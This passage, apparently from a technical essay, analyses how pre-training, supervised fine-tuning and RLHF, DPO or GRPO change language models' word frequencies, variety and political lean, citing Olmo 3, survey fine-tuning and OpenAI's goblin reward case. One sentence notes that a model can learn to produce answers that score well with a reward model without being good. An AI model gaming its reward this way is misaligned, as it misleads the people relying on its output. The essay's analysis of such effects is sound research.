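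The paper reports ratios as percentages, but the table gives them as multiples, so a ratio of 1 (100% in the paper) means no change.

| Feature | Frequency in the Pile | Frequency in Dolma | Mean ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.034% | 0.000042% | 169 | 2,097 (OLMo 1B, instruction-tuned) |
| "Delve into" | 0.00006% | 0.00042% | 37 | 178 (Llama 3.1 8B, base) |
| Semicolons | 0.876% | 0.140% | 0.03 | 0.12 (OLMo 1B, base) |

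Some of these ratios depend heavily on the choice of corpus. Headers were about 800 times as common in the Pile sample as in the Dolma sample. If the Dolma sample contained about 30 million tokens, as the Pile sample did, it had only about 13 headers. The instruction-tuned OLMo model would have a header ratio of about 2.6 if measured against the Pile, instead of 2,097. Excluding this model lowers the mean header ratio from 169 to about 8.

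Semicolons may also be rare in the output for more than one reason. The Pile includes a lot of computer code, where semicolons often end a line, which probably helps explain why they are six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma. An essay would contain few semicolons even if the model's probabilities were perfect. The temperature could contribute too. If a full stop has a probability of 99% and a semicolon 1%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the semicolon's probability to 0.14%.

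All 15 prompts ask for explanatory essays, so a general corpus is the wrong baseline for judging whether the models learned the right probabilities. The paper calls this mismatch context shift and gives it as the main source of the extreme ratios. It adds that features such as headers reinforce themselves, because a text with one header is likely to have more. Both effects are plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much of a ratio they explain. That would require a comparison with essays people wrote in response to the same prompts.

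The paper also argues that post-training does not make these differences worse. It compares four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds no statistically significant change in the ratios:

| Model | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
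| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The mean ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it became 13 times as large. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and tests on so few features can easily miss one. If an ordinary paired t-test compares two models on 24 features and only one feature changes, the p-value will be 0.33 whether that change is tenfold or a thousandfold. This is because a larger change increases the spread between features in proportion to the average.

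The OLMo result comes close to this case. Headers account for about 87 of the 104.60, so most of the increase depends on Dolma's very low header count. But the other 23 features have a mean ratio of about 18, more than twice the base model's average, so the four pairs do not support the conclusion that post-training adds nothing.

A mean of ratios can also be close to 1 when the individual ratios are not. The paper reports on four small Pythia models trained with different strengths of confidence penalty. The mean ratio rose from 0.63 with no penalty to 0.78 with the strongest, which the paper treats as an improvement. But in the output of the model with the strongest penalty, "landscape" was 3.4 times as common as in the corpus, and em dashes were only an eighth as common. That model was also far worse at predicting real text, with a perplexity of 787, compared with 48 for the model without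 a penalty.

### Comparing texts that start from the same context

A fairer test gives a model the beginning of a human text and compares its continuation with the real one. If the model's conditional probabilities were right, the two sets of continuations would have the same means, apart from random variation. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues ran this test in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), using texts from six genres, including academic papers, news, fiction and speech. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. All six models produced usable output for 8,290 texts.

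The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as the human writers. They also used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. This overuse may come from the rewards used in post-training, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-4o with its base model.

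Reinhart and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with human writers. The base models used most grammatical features and words at rates much closer to the human rates than the instruction-tuned models did. The larger Llama model generally differed from human writing in the same ways as the smaller one. All the models received the same texts as prompts, so a difference in subject or genre between the prompts and a general corpus cannot explain why the base and instruction-tuned models differ.

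The base models still did not match human writing. A simple classifier distinguished their text from human text about 75% of the time, and a more flexible one was usually right over 90% of the time. Word frequencies can be misleading when a model gets stuck repeating itself. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times. The base Llama model with the highest ratio for "delve into" in the 24-feature study may have had a similar problem, since that ratio also counts every repetition.

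Milička and colleagues also found that some base models were closest to human style. Continuations from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the real ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other. The comparison with instruction-tuned models is imperfect because those models needed an instruction to continue the text and the base models did not.

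Gude and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem. They gave models a headline and the first three words of a news article, and found that recent instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammatical structures and word types than older base models. But the two groups also differed in size, training data and prompts. The older base models used a wider range of word types than the *New York Times* journalists who wrote the original articles, so text that is less varied than a base model's is not always less varied than human writing.

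Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested whether the prompt format could explain the difference. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. Across news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, the base models' text shared longer word sequences with a large corpus of mostly human writing than the post-trained models' text did. Human text shared the longest sequences.

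Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The post-trained models received their openings in a chat format, while the base models received them as plain text. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the post-trained versions' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher. The prompt format therefore explains part of the difference, but post-training also changes what a model writes from the same opening. A detection rate measures how easily a classifier can recognise the text, not how far the mean of any particular feature has moved.

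## How fine-tuning on chosen examples changes the target

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. It uses the same log loss as pre-training but replaces the corpus with a much smaller set of prompts and answers that the developer has chosen. People write some of these answers, and other language models write many of the rest. The loss is now lowest for a model that matches the chosen answers, and it no longer includes the original corpus.

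Suppose a developer takes a perfect model of the colour corpus and fine-tunes it on answers that are 20% red, 70% blue and 10% green. With enough examples and training, the model approaches those proportions, and the mean of "says red" falls from 60% to 20%. The model's amplification ratio for red is then 0.33 relative to the original corpus and 1 relative to the fine-tuning set.

The mean of the combined pre-training and fine-tuning data would not predict this result. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues list 22.4 terabytes of pre-training data and 1.41 gigabytes of fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data is about 0.006% of the total, so it hardly affects the combined mean. But the model trains only on that data during fine-tuning, so the data influences the output far more than its size suggests.

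Fine-tuning preserves much of what a model learned in pre-training, because it starts from the pre-trained parameters and usually makes fairly small changes to them. A few thousand example answers are too few to teach a model grammar or geography, so they mainly raise the probability of some texts the model could already write. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, limits the change further by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of extra ones.

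### Is a loss of variety inevitable?

If fine-tuning moves a model towards its new target, a varied target should produce varied output. But Xie and Xie (2025) argue in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* that generative models inherently regress toward the mean, so their output always varies less than the real world does.

Their first reason is that people differ in endless ways but a model has a finite number of parameters, so it has to treat similar cases alike and loses the remaining variation. This does not follow, because limited capacity can leave variety unchanged or even increase it. The bell curve fitted to zeros and tens has exactly the variance of its data, and the letter-frequency model trained on AA and BB produces four different texts instead of two. Their second reason is that developers tend to choose sampling settings that favour likely tokens. This is correct,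 but it concerns the settings and not the model.

Xie and Xie also ran two experiments with ChatGPT. In the first, they asked it to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in an American survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, ChatGPT predicted nearly the same income for everyone who shared them, and its predictions varied much less than real incomes. Adding each person's occupation, and then their earlier incomes, made the predictions more varied, though they still regressed toward the mean.

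A good forecaster's predictions would do the same. Suppose half of all workers have a job that pays either $20,000 or $60,000, with equal probability, and the rest have a job that pays either $40,000 or $80,000, also with equal probability. Under squared error, the best prediction is $40,000 for everyone in the first job and $60,000 for everyone in the second. These predictions have the right mean, $50,000, but their standard deviation is $10,000, compared with about $22,000 for real incomes. A forecaster who didn't know the workers' jobs would do best to predict $50,000 for everyone.

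Xie and Xie explain why detailed prompts help by splitting the total variance into the variance between contexts and the average variance within them. They argue that a more detailed prompt usually adds more variance between contexts than it removes within them. For a perfect model sampled at temperature 1, the two changes cancel exactly, because the total variance does not depend on how finely the prompts divide the population. The increase they observed therefore means that ChatGPT's answers varied too little within each context, as can be expected when a model is asked for a prediction.

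Their second experiment is better evidence because ChatGPT had to write text instead of giving a best guess. It wrote its own versions of 2,000 scientific abstracts, given each paper's subject, its title, a summary or the full abstract. The less information it had, the more its abstracts resembled one another. They were nearly as varied as the originals only when ChatGPT had the full abstract to polish. A perfect model given only the subject would describe a different paper each time, so some variety was missing. But ChatGPT is post-trained, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of its post-training and sampling settings from a limit that all generative models share.

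### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT could bring variety to the human level. They used four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. All four were already instruction-tuned, so their starting points reflected earlier post-training as well as pre-training.

The team fine-tuned the models on answers to three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, which cover the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a question with lettered answers. The researchers read each model's probability for each letter directly, so sampling settings did not affect the results.

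They divided the model's collision probability by the share of pairs of real respondents in the same group who gave the same answer. A collision ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as people are. At a ratio of 2, it has in effect half as many answers to choose from. On the General Social Survey, the median ratios across questions and groups were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest ratio at any amount of data | With all 4.7 million examples |
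|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Before fine-tuning, every model except the smaller Qwen had a median ratio between 1.61 and 2.92 across the three surveys. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples, each of which was one person's answer to one question, the median was within 10% of human variety for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning trained less than 1% as many parameters as the models contained, so a shortage of parameters had not caused the missing variety.

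A little fine-tuning can be worse than none. The smaller Qwen model began with almost exactly human variety on the General Social Survey, but small fine-tuning sets more than doubled its collision ratio before larger ones brought it back down. The same happened to a lesser degree on the other two surveys. Variation between small samples tends to reduce variety, as the bias-variance decomposition implies, but separating that effect from bias would take many runs for each amount of data.

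A model can also match the variety of human answers without matching the answers themselves. A model that answered red 10% of the time, blue 30% and green 60% would have the same collision probability as the colour corpus, but with the shares of red and green swapped. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's and the respondents' probabilities for any set of answers. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was at least 0.32 for every model and survey, including the smaller Qwen model, whose ratios were nearly perfect, and it reached 0.76. After fine-tuning on all the data, it was between 0.06 and 0.11.

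The improvement held for respondents whose answers the models had not trained on, but the questions were the same. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a generative model must lose variety. It does not show that fine-tuning on one survey would produce human-like variety on another survey or in longer answers.

### Fine-tuning on computer programs

To study longer output, Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming-contest problems. They fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs that had passed the contests' checks, then had each model write 32 programs per problem at temperature 1.

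Two long programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches. They converted each program into a tree of its structure, ignoring comments, layout and variable names, and then counted the fewest changes that would turn one tree into another. The collision ratio in this experiment is the average similarity between a model's programs, divided by the average similarity between people's programs for the same problem.

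| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

Both Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning moved all four medians closer to 1. The Qwen starting points are weaker evidence than the survey results because the ratios cover only valid Python, and more than six in seven of the larger Qwen model's attempts were not valid. That model writes out its reasoning by default, and the researchers limited each output to 1,024 tokens, so it may often have reached the limit before finishing a program.

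### When more examples reduce variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that more fine-tuning data can also make output less varied. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, whereas larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed but did not close the gap between the two versions.

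In the team's own SFT runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely produced less varied output, and adding examples reduced variety further. This is compatible with the survey results because the targets differed. Suppose one set of colour answers is 40% red, 35% blue and 25% green, and another is 90% red and 10% blue. If a model of the colour corpus starts with a collision probability of 0.46, training on more examples from the first set moves it towards 0.35, while training on more from the second moves it towards 0.82. The larger models lost more variety in the story experiment probably because they were better at matching a narrow target.

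Springer and colleagues propose keeping the variety of the pre-training corpus while changing the style of the answers. They write the probability of answer y to prompt x as a sum over possible contents z, such as topics or settings:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

R is the distribution of what answers are about, and Q is the distribution of how they express it. Ordinary SFT moves both towards the fine-tuning set. Suppose the answers in that set are all polite sentences, with 90% naming red and 10% naming blue. A developer who wants only the politeness would like to take Q from the fine-tuning set and keep R at the original 60/30/10.

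To do this, the researchers put a short description of the content in front of each pre-training document, so that the model learned to write a description and then a matching text. During fine-tuning, they included descriptions of the answers but left the description tokens out of the loss. To answer a new prompt, the model first samples a description and then an answer to fit it. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned model with 2.5 billion parameters. Training on the answers can still shift the distribution of descriptions, because it changes parameters that also produce them, but most of the variety survived in these tests.

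### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 developers released the model from each stage of post-training, along with the data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters, to find where in post-training variety disappears. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values.

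Their main measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, with the meaning of each answer represented as a list of numbers. It is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing. They compared every model with the base model, not with people, so a model that scored lower than the base model could in principle be closer to human variety.

The releases follow three routes from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

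| Route | SFT | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, because the developers built the Instruct model on top of the fine-tuned Think model. The first round reduced diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second, which used a different set of examples, raised it to 62%.

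Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples came from. Two closely related reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million Think examples, while the 2.2 million Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. A narrower target would explain the larger loss. But the two sets differed in more than their sources, because the Instruct examples also left out the written reasoning and added requests to use other software.

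Training on preference pairs removed much more variety from the Instruct model, perhaps because it had more variety left at that point. Some effects were the reverse of the average. On grade-school mathematics, the preference stage made the Instruct model's answers more varied, and reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity, far more than its average effect.

On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

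The team also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to check whether reasoning first was restricting the answers. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task, but it did partly recover in their results for summaries. On one set of news articles, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 without reasoning, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of mistakes. Skipping the reasoning changed diversity very little on most of the other tasks.

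### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, and that loss of variety is desirable. The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

For six tasks with answers that software can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. Suppose that red and blue are acceptable answers in the colour corpus and green is a mistake. For a perfect model of the corpus, the chance that two answers differ is 0.54 overall and 0.44 among acceptable answers. The table compares it with two fine-tuned models that never say green:

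| | Red | Blue | Green | Two answers differ | Two acceptable answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Mistakes removed | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mistakes removed and choice narrowed | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the second row, all of the lost variety comes from removing mistakes. In the third row, overall variety falls by 0.36, and reduced variety among acceptable answers accounts for 0.26 of that, or nearly three-quarters.

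In the Olmo 3 models, the share of the loss that remained among correct answers varied by task. It was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of their apparent meaning, the Think model's correct solutions were quite alike.

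This method doesn't work for stories or contested questions, which have no list of correct answers. Diversity on the story prompts fell by about 63% in both the Think and Instruct models, although a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think model's diversity fell by 78%. Some of the lost answers were probably incoherent or off topic, but others may have expressed reasonable views that the model now rarely gives, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two.

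### Political content at each stage

Fine-tuning can move a mean as well as reduce variety. Political content is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured the same statistic in the data for every stage. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all the corpora they compared, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. For OLMo 2, which they labelled with a different classifier, the counts were:

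| Stage of OLMo 2 | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning for each right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| SFT | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The fine-tuning set contains a much smaller proportion of political documents than the pre-training corpus, but the ones it has lean further left. This may be partly because developers use post-training to make models polite and harmless. The most common political topics in the post-training data included inclusive education, gender equality and restrictions on hate speech.

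The researchers also classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. The next table gives the share in favour among OLMo 2 training documents that took a side, calculated from their counts:

| Policy | Pre-training | SFT | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| Liberal society | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| Larger welfare state | 77% | 92% | 89% |
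| Open foreign policy | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Law and order | 42% | 31% | 39% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Liberal economic policy | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 22% | 23% | 11% |

Across the eight policies, the pre-training and SFT columns correlate at 0.93, but support for environmental protection is 17 percentage points higher in the fine-tuning set, and support for restrictive migration policy is 25 points lower. Some of the SFT figures come from fewer than 100 documents, so their exact values are uncertain. But in Olmo 3, the stance in the fine-tuning set was also significantly stronger than in the pre-training corpora on five of the eight policies.

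Similar gaps can exist despite the average correlation of 0.88 between the stances of training data and models. The correlation also can't be used to identify which data a model learned from, because the four pre-training corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model trained on one of them would probably correlate well with the other three.

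Comparing models before and after post-training gives better evidence about when the lean appears. The OLMo 2 base model already favoured the policies usually associated with the left, apart from a neutral position on law and order, and the post-trained versions leaned the same way, so the direction predates fine-tuning. The base model's stances were slightly weaker on most policies, but Ceron and colleagues caution that it also answered less consistently. If a model picks at random between support and opposition half the time, and supports a policy in 90% of its other answers, its measured support is 70%. Fine-tuning that removed the random answers would raise the figure to 90% without changing the others, so the stronger stances after SFT could reflect a new target, more consistent answers or both.

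## How rewards and preferences reweight the output

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model new texts to match. The later stages of post-training mostly score answers instead, making those that score well more likely and those that score badly less likely. The result still depends on the original distribution, because the score only multiplies the probability each answer already had.

### Where the scores come from

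In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can then score any answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often people choose each answer:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + exp[R(B) − R(A)])

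Here R(A) is the score, or reward, of answer A. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the comparisons between them. The language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score.

Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming by comparing them with a known solution or by running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever possible. A checking program always gives the same answer the same score. A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so a language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. But no program can check whether a reply is helpful in general, so developers still need reward models for most conversation.

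*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes GRPO, the most common algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and each earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every normalized reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

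### The reward-tilting formula

A model trained only to maximise its average reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if they were nonsense that happened to fool the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the new model's probability, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

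Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the reference model. To find the best q, define a distribution

G(y) = p(y) exp[R(y) / β] / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Rearranging this gives R(y) = β log [G(y) / p(y)] + β log Z. Substituting that for R(y) in the first expression turns it into

β log Z − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / G(y)]

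The first term does not depend on q. The sum in the second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals G, so G is the optimum. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose raters of the colour corpus like blue, so blue earns a reward of 1 and the other colours earn 0. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the probability of blue is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, before rescaling:

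| Penalty strength β | Red | Blue | Green | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 40% | 54% | 7% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 76% | 3% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.002% | 1.00 |

With the strongest penalty, the output is slightly more varied than before, because the reward favours a colour that was not the most common. With the weakest penalty, red appears about once in 11,000 answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means people chose red over blue in 27% of comparisons, so the output does not match the average of people's preferences either.

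G is the same exponential tilt that explains why pre-training matches means, with the reward as the statistic. In pre-training, tilting a model lowers its log loss until its output mean equals the data mean. In reward training, the developer sets the amount of tilt, 1/β, and the formula does not include the data mean, so the tilt need not stop where the two means match.

A reward also changes the means of statistics that nobody chose to reward. As 1/β increases, the mean of any statistic changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward across the model's answers. If longer answers tend to score higher, the output gets longer, even if the raters didn't care about length.

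Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses an answer's reward as β log [q(y) / p(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers, so the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the new model, the reference model and β. Developers can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using log loss to predict which one people chose. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are ample, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

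### When raters prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α times its log-probability under the base model, where α measures the strength of the bias. If the base model is also the reference model, the optimum becomes

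G(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp[true quality of y / β]

Among answers of equal quality, the bias raises every probability to a power greater than 1, as a temperature below 1 does. If α equals β, the power is 2. In the colour corpus, where no answer is better than another, the bias then has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. In longer texts their effects differ, because temperature acts on each token's probability, while the bias acts on the probability of the whole answer.

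To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

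This is good evidence that ratings favour probable text, but some of the preference may not be bias. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear writing may also be more probable. The size of the effect on training is also uncertain, because the team fitted α to log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average over the answer's tokens, the fitted value of 0.57 corresponds to an α of only about 0.003 in the formula for a 200-token answer. The power would then be 1.03 at a β of 0.1, which is hardly noticeable, but 3.9 at a β of 0.001.

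Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would reproduce it.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes changing the prompt as a remedy. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A request for one joke will most likely produce a stock joke, whereas the most likely reply to a request for a distribution should be a range of jokes resembling what the base model learned. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more.

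Much of the benefit may come simply from asking for several answers in one prompt. The figures of 1.6 to 2.1 compare the method with asking for one answer at a time, and Liu and colleagues found that asking for all the answers together makes them more varied.

The probabilities a model writes in its answer are also generated text, and they need not match its training data or its own token probabilities. In an example from the original paper, a model asked for US states assigns a probability of 17% to Alaska and 12% to Vermont. Both figures seem far too high for states with so few people, so the list is varied but not representative.

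### Does the objective itself cause mode collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the best possible solution to the training objective often lacks variety, even if developers have unlimited computing power and good data and optimise perfectly. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum, where Z cancels:

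G(a) / G(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

A small difference in reward can therefore produce an enormous difference in probability if the penalty is weak. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.001, which the researchers describe as common, the answer with a reward 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models almost never give two good stories exactly the same score, so at this setting nearly all the probability goes to whichever story scores highest.

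Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because every correct answer earns the same reward. But the exponential is then 1 for any two correct answers, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If red and blue count as correct in the colour corpus and green does not, training with a weak penalty gives 67% red and 33% blue.

The paper's title is too strong for this case. The researchers count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a reference model that solves a problem one way 99% of the time and another way 1% of the time has already collapsed, and equal rewards leave that imbalance unchanged. The optimum loses variety among correct answers only when their rewards differ and the penalty is weak enough for the difference to matter.

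Their own experiment suggests that training can leave a model's output less varied than it would be at the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Under the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not change, so the objective alone cannot explain the collapse unless the model almost never wrote 2 to begin with. Chance probably contributed. When a batch happens to contain more 1s than 2s, training reinforces 1, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance.

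GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rarer correct answers a larger reward. They choose a common high-scoring answer as an anchor. Every other good answer then gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of the anchor's probability divided by its own, both taken from the reference model. In the colour corpus with a β of 0.5, blue would get a reward of 1.35 and red a reward of 1, and the optimum would be 49% red, 49% blue and 1% green. In the number experiment, many runs with this correction produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. On open-ended questions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gave more functionally distinct answers with the correction than with the usual algorithms, but its answers were no more varied by a measure of meaning. The correction aims for equal probabilities, so it doesn't restore the data's proportions either.

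Other researchers trace the problem to different parts of the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. Measured from the new model to the target, the divergence heavily penalises text that the target makes unlikely, but is more lenient about leaving out some of the target's likely text. The direction matters when a model cannot represent the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target in either direction.

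Reversing the KL divergence in the penalty changes the target, but perhaps not by much. In the example with a reward of 1 for blue and a β of 0.5, the usual penalty gives 21% red, 76% blue and 3% green, while the reversed one gives 25%, 71% and 4%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only limiting the collapse. That fits the tilting formula, in which a weaker penalty gives the reward more influence.

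*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. But the theorem still holds if that probability is 1 in 10⁴³, which is too low for any user to ever see the answer.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a reward changed a model's mean output without anyone intending it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal habits. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors.

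The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, Nerdy, included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

The prompt accounted for only part of this. OpenAI took answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

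Even a small advantage of this kind could matter. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, and the mention adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. With a β of 0.25, the tilting formula gives an optimum that mentions goblins in 7% of answers. OpenAI has not published the actual rewards, the penalty, or the word's frequency in its training data, so outsiders cannot calculate an amplification ratio.

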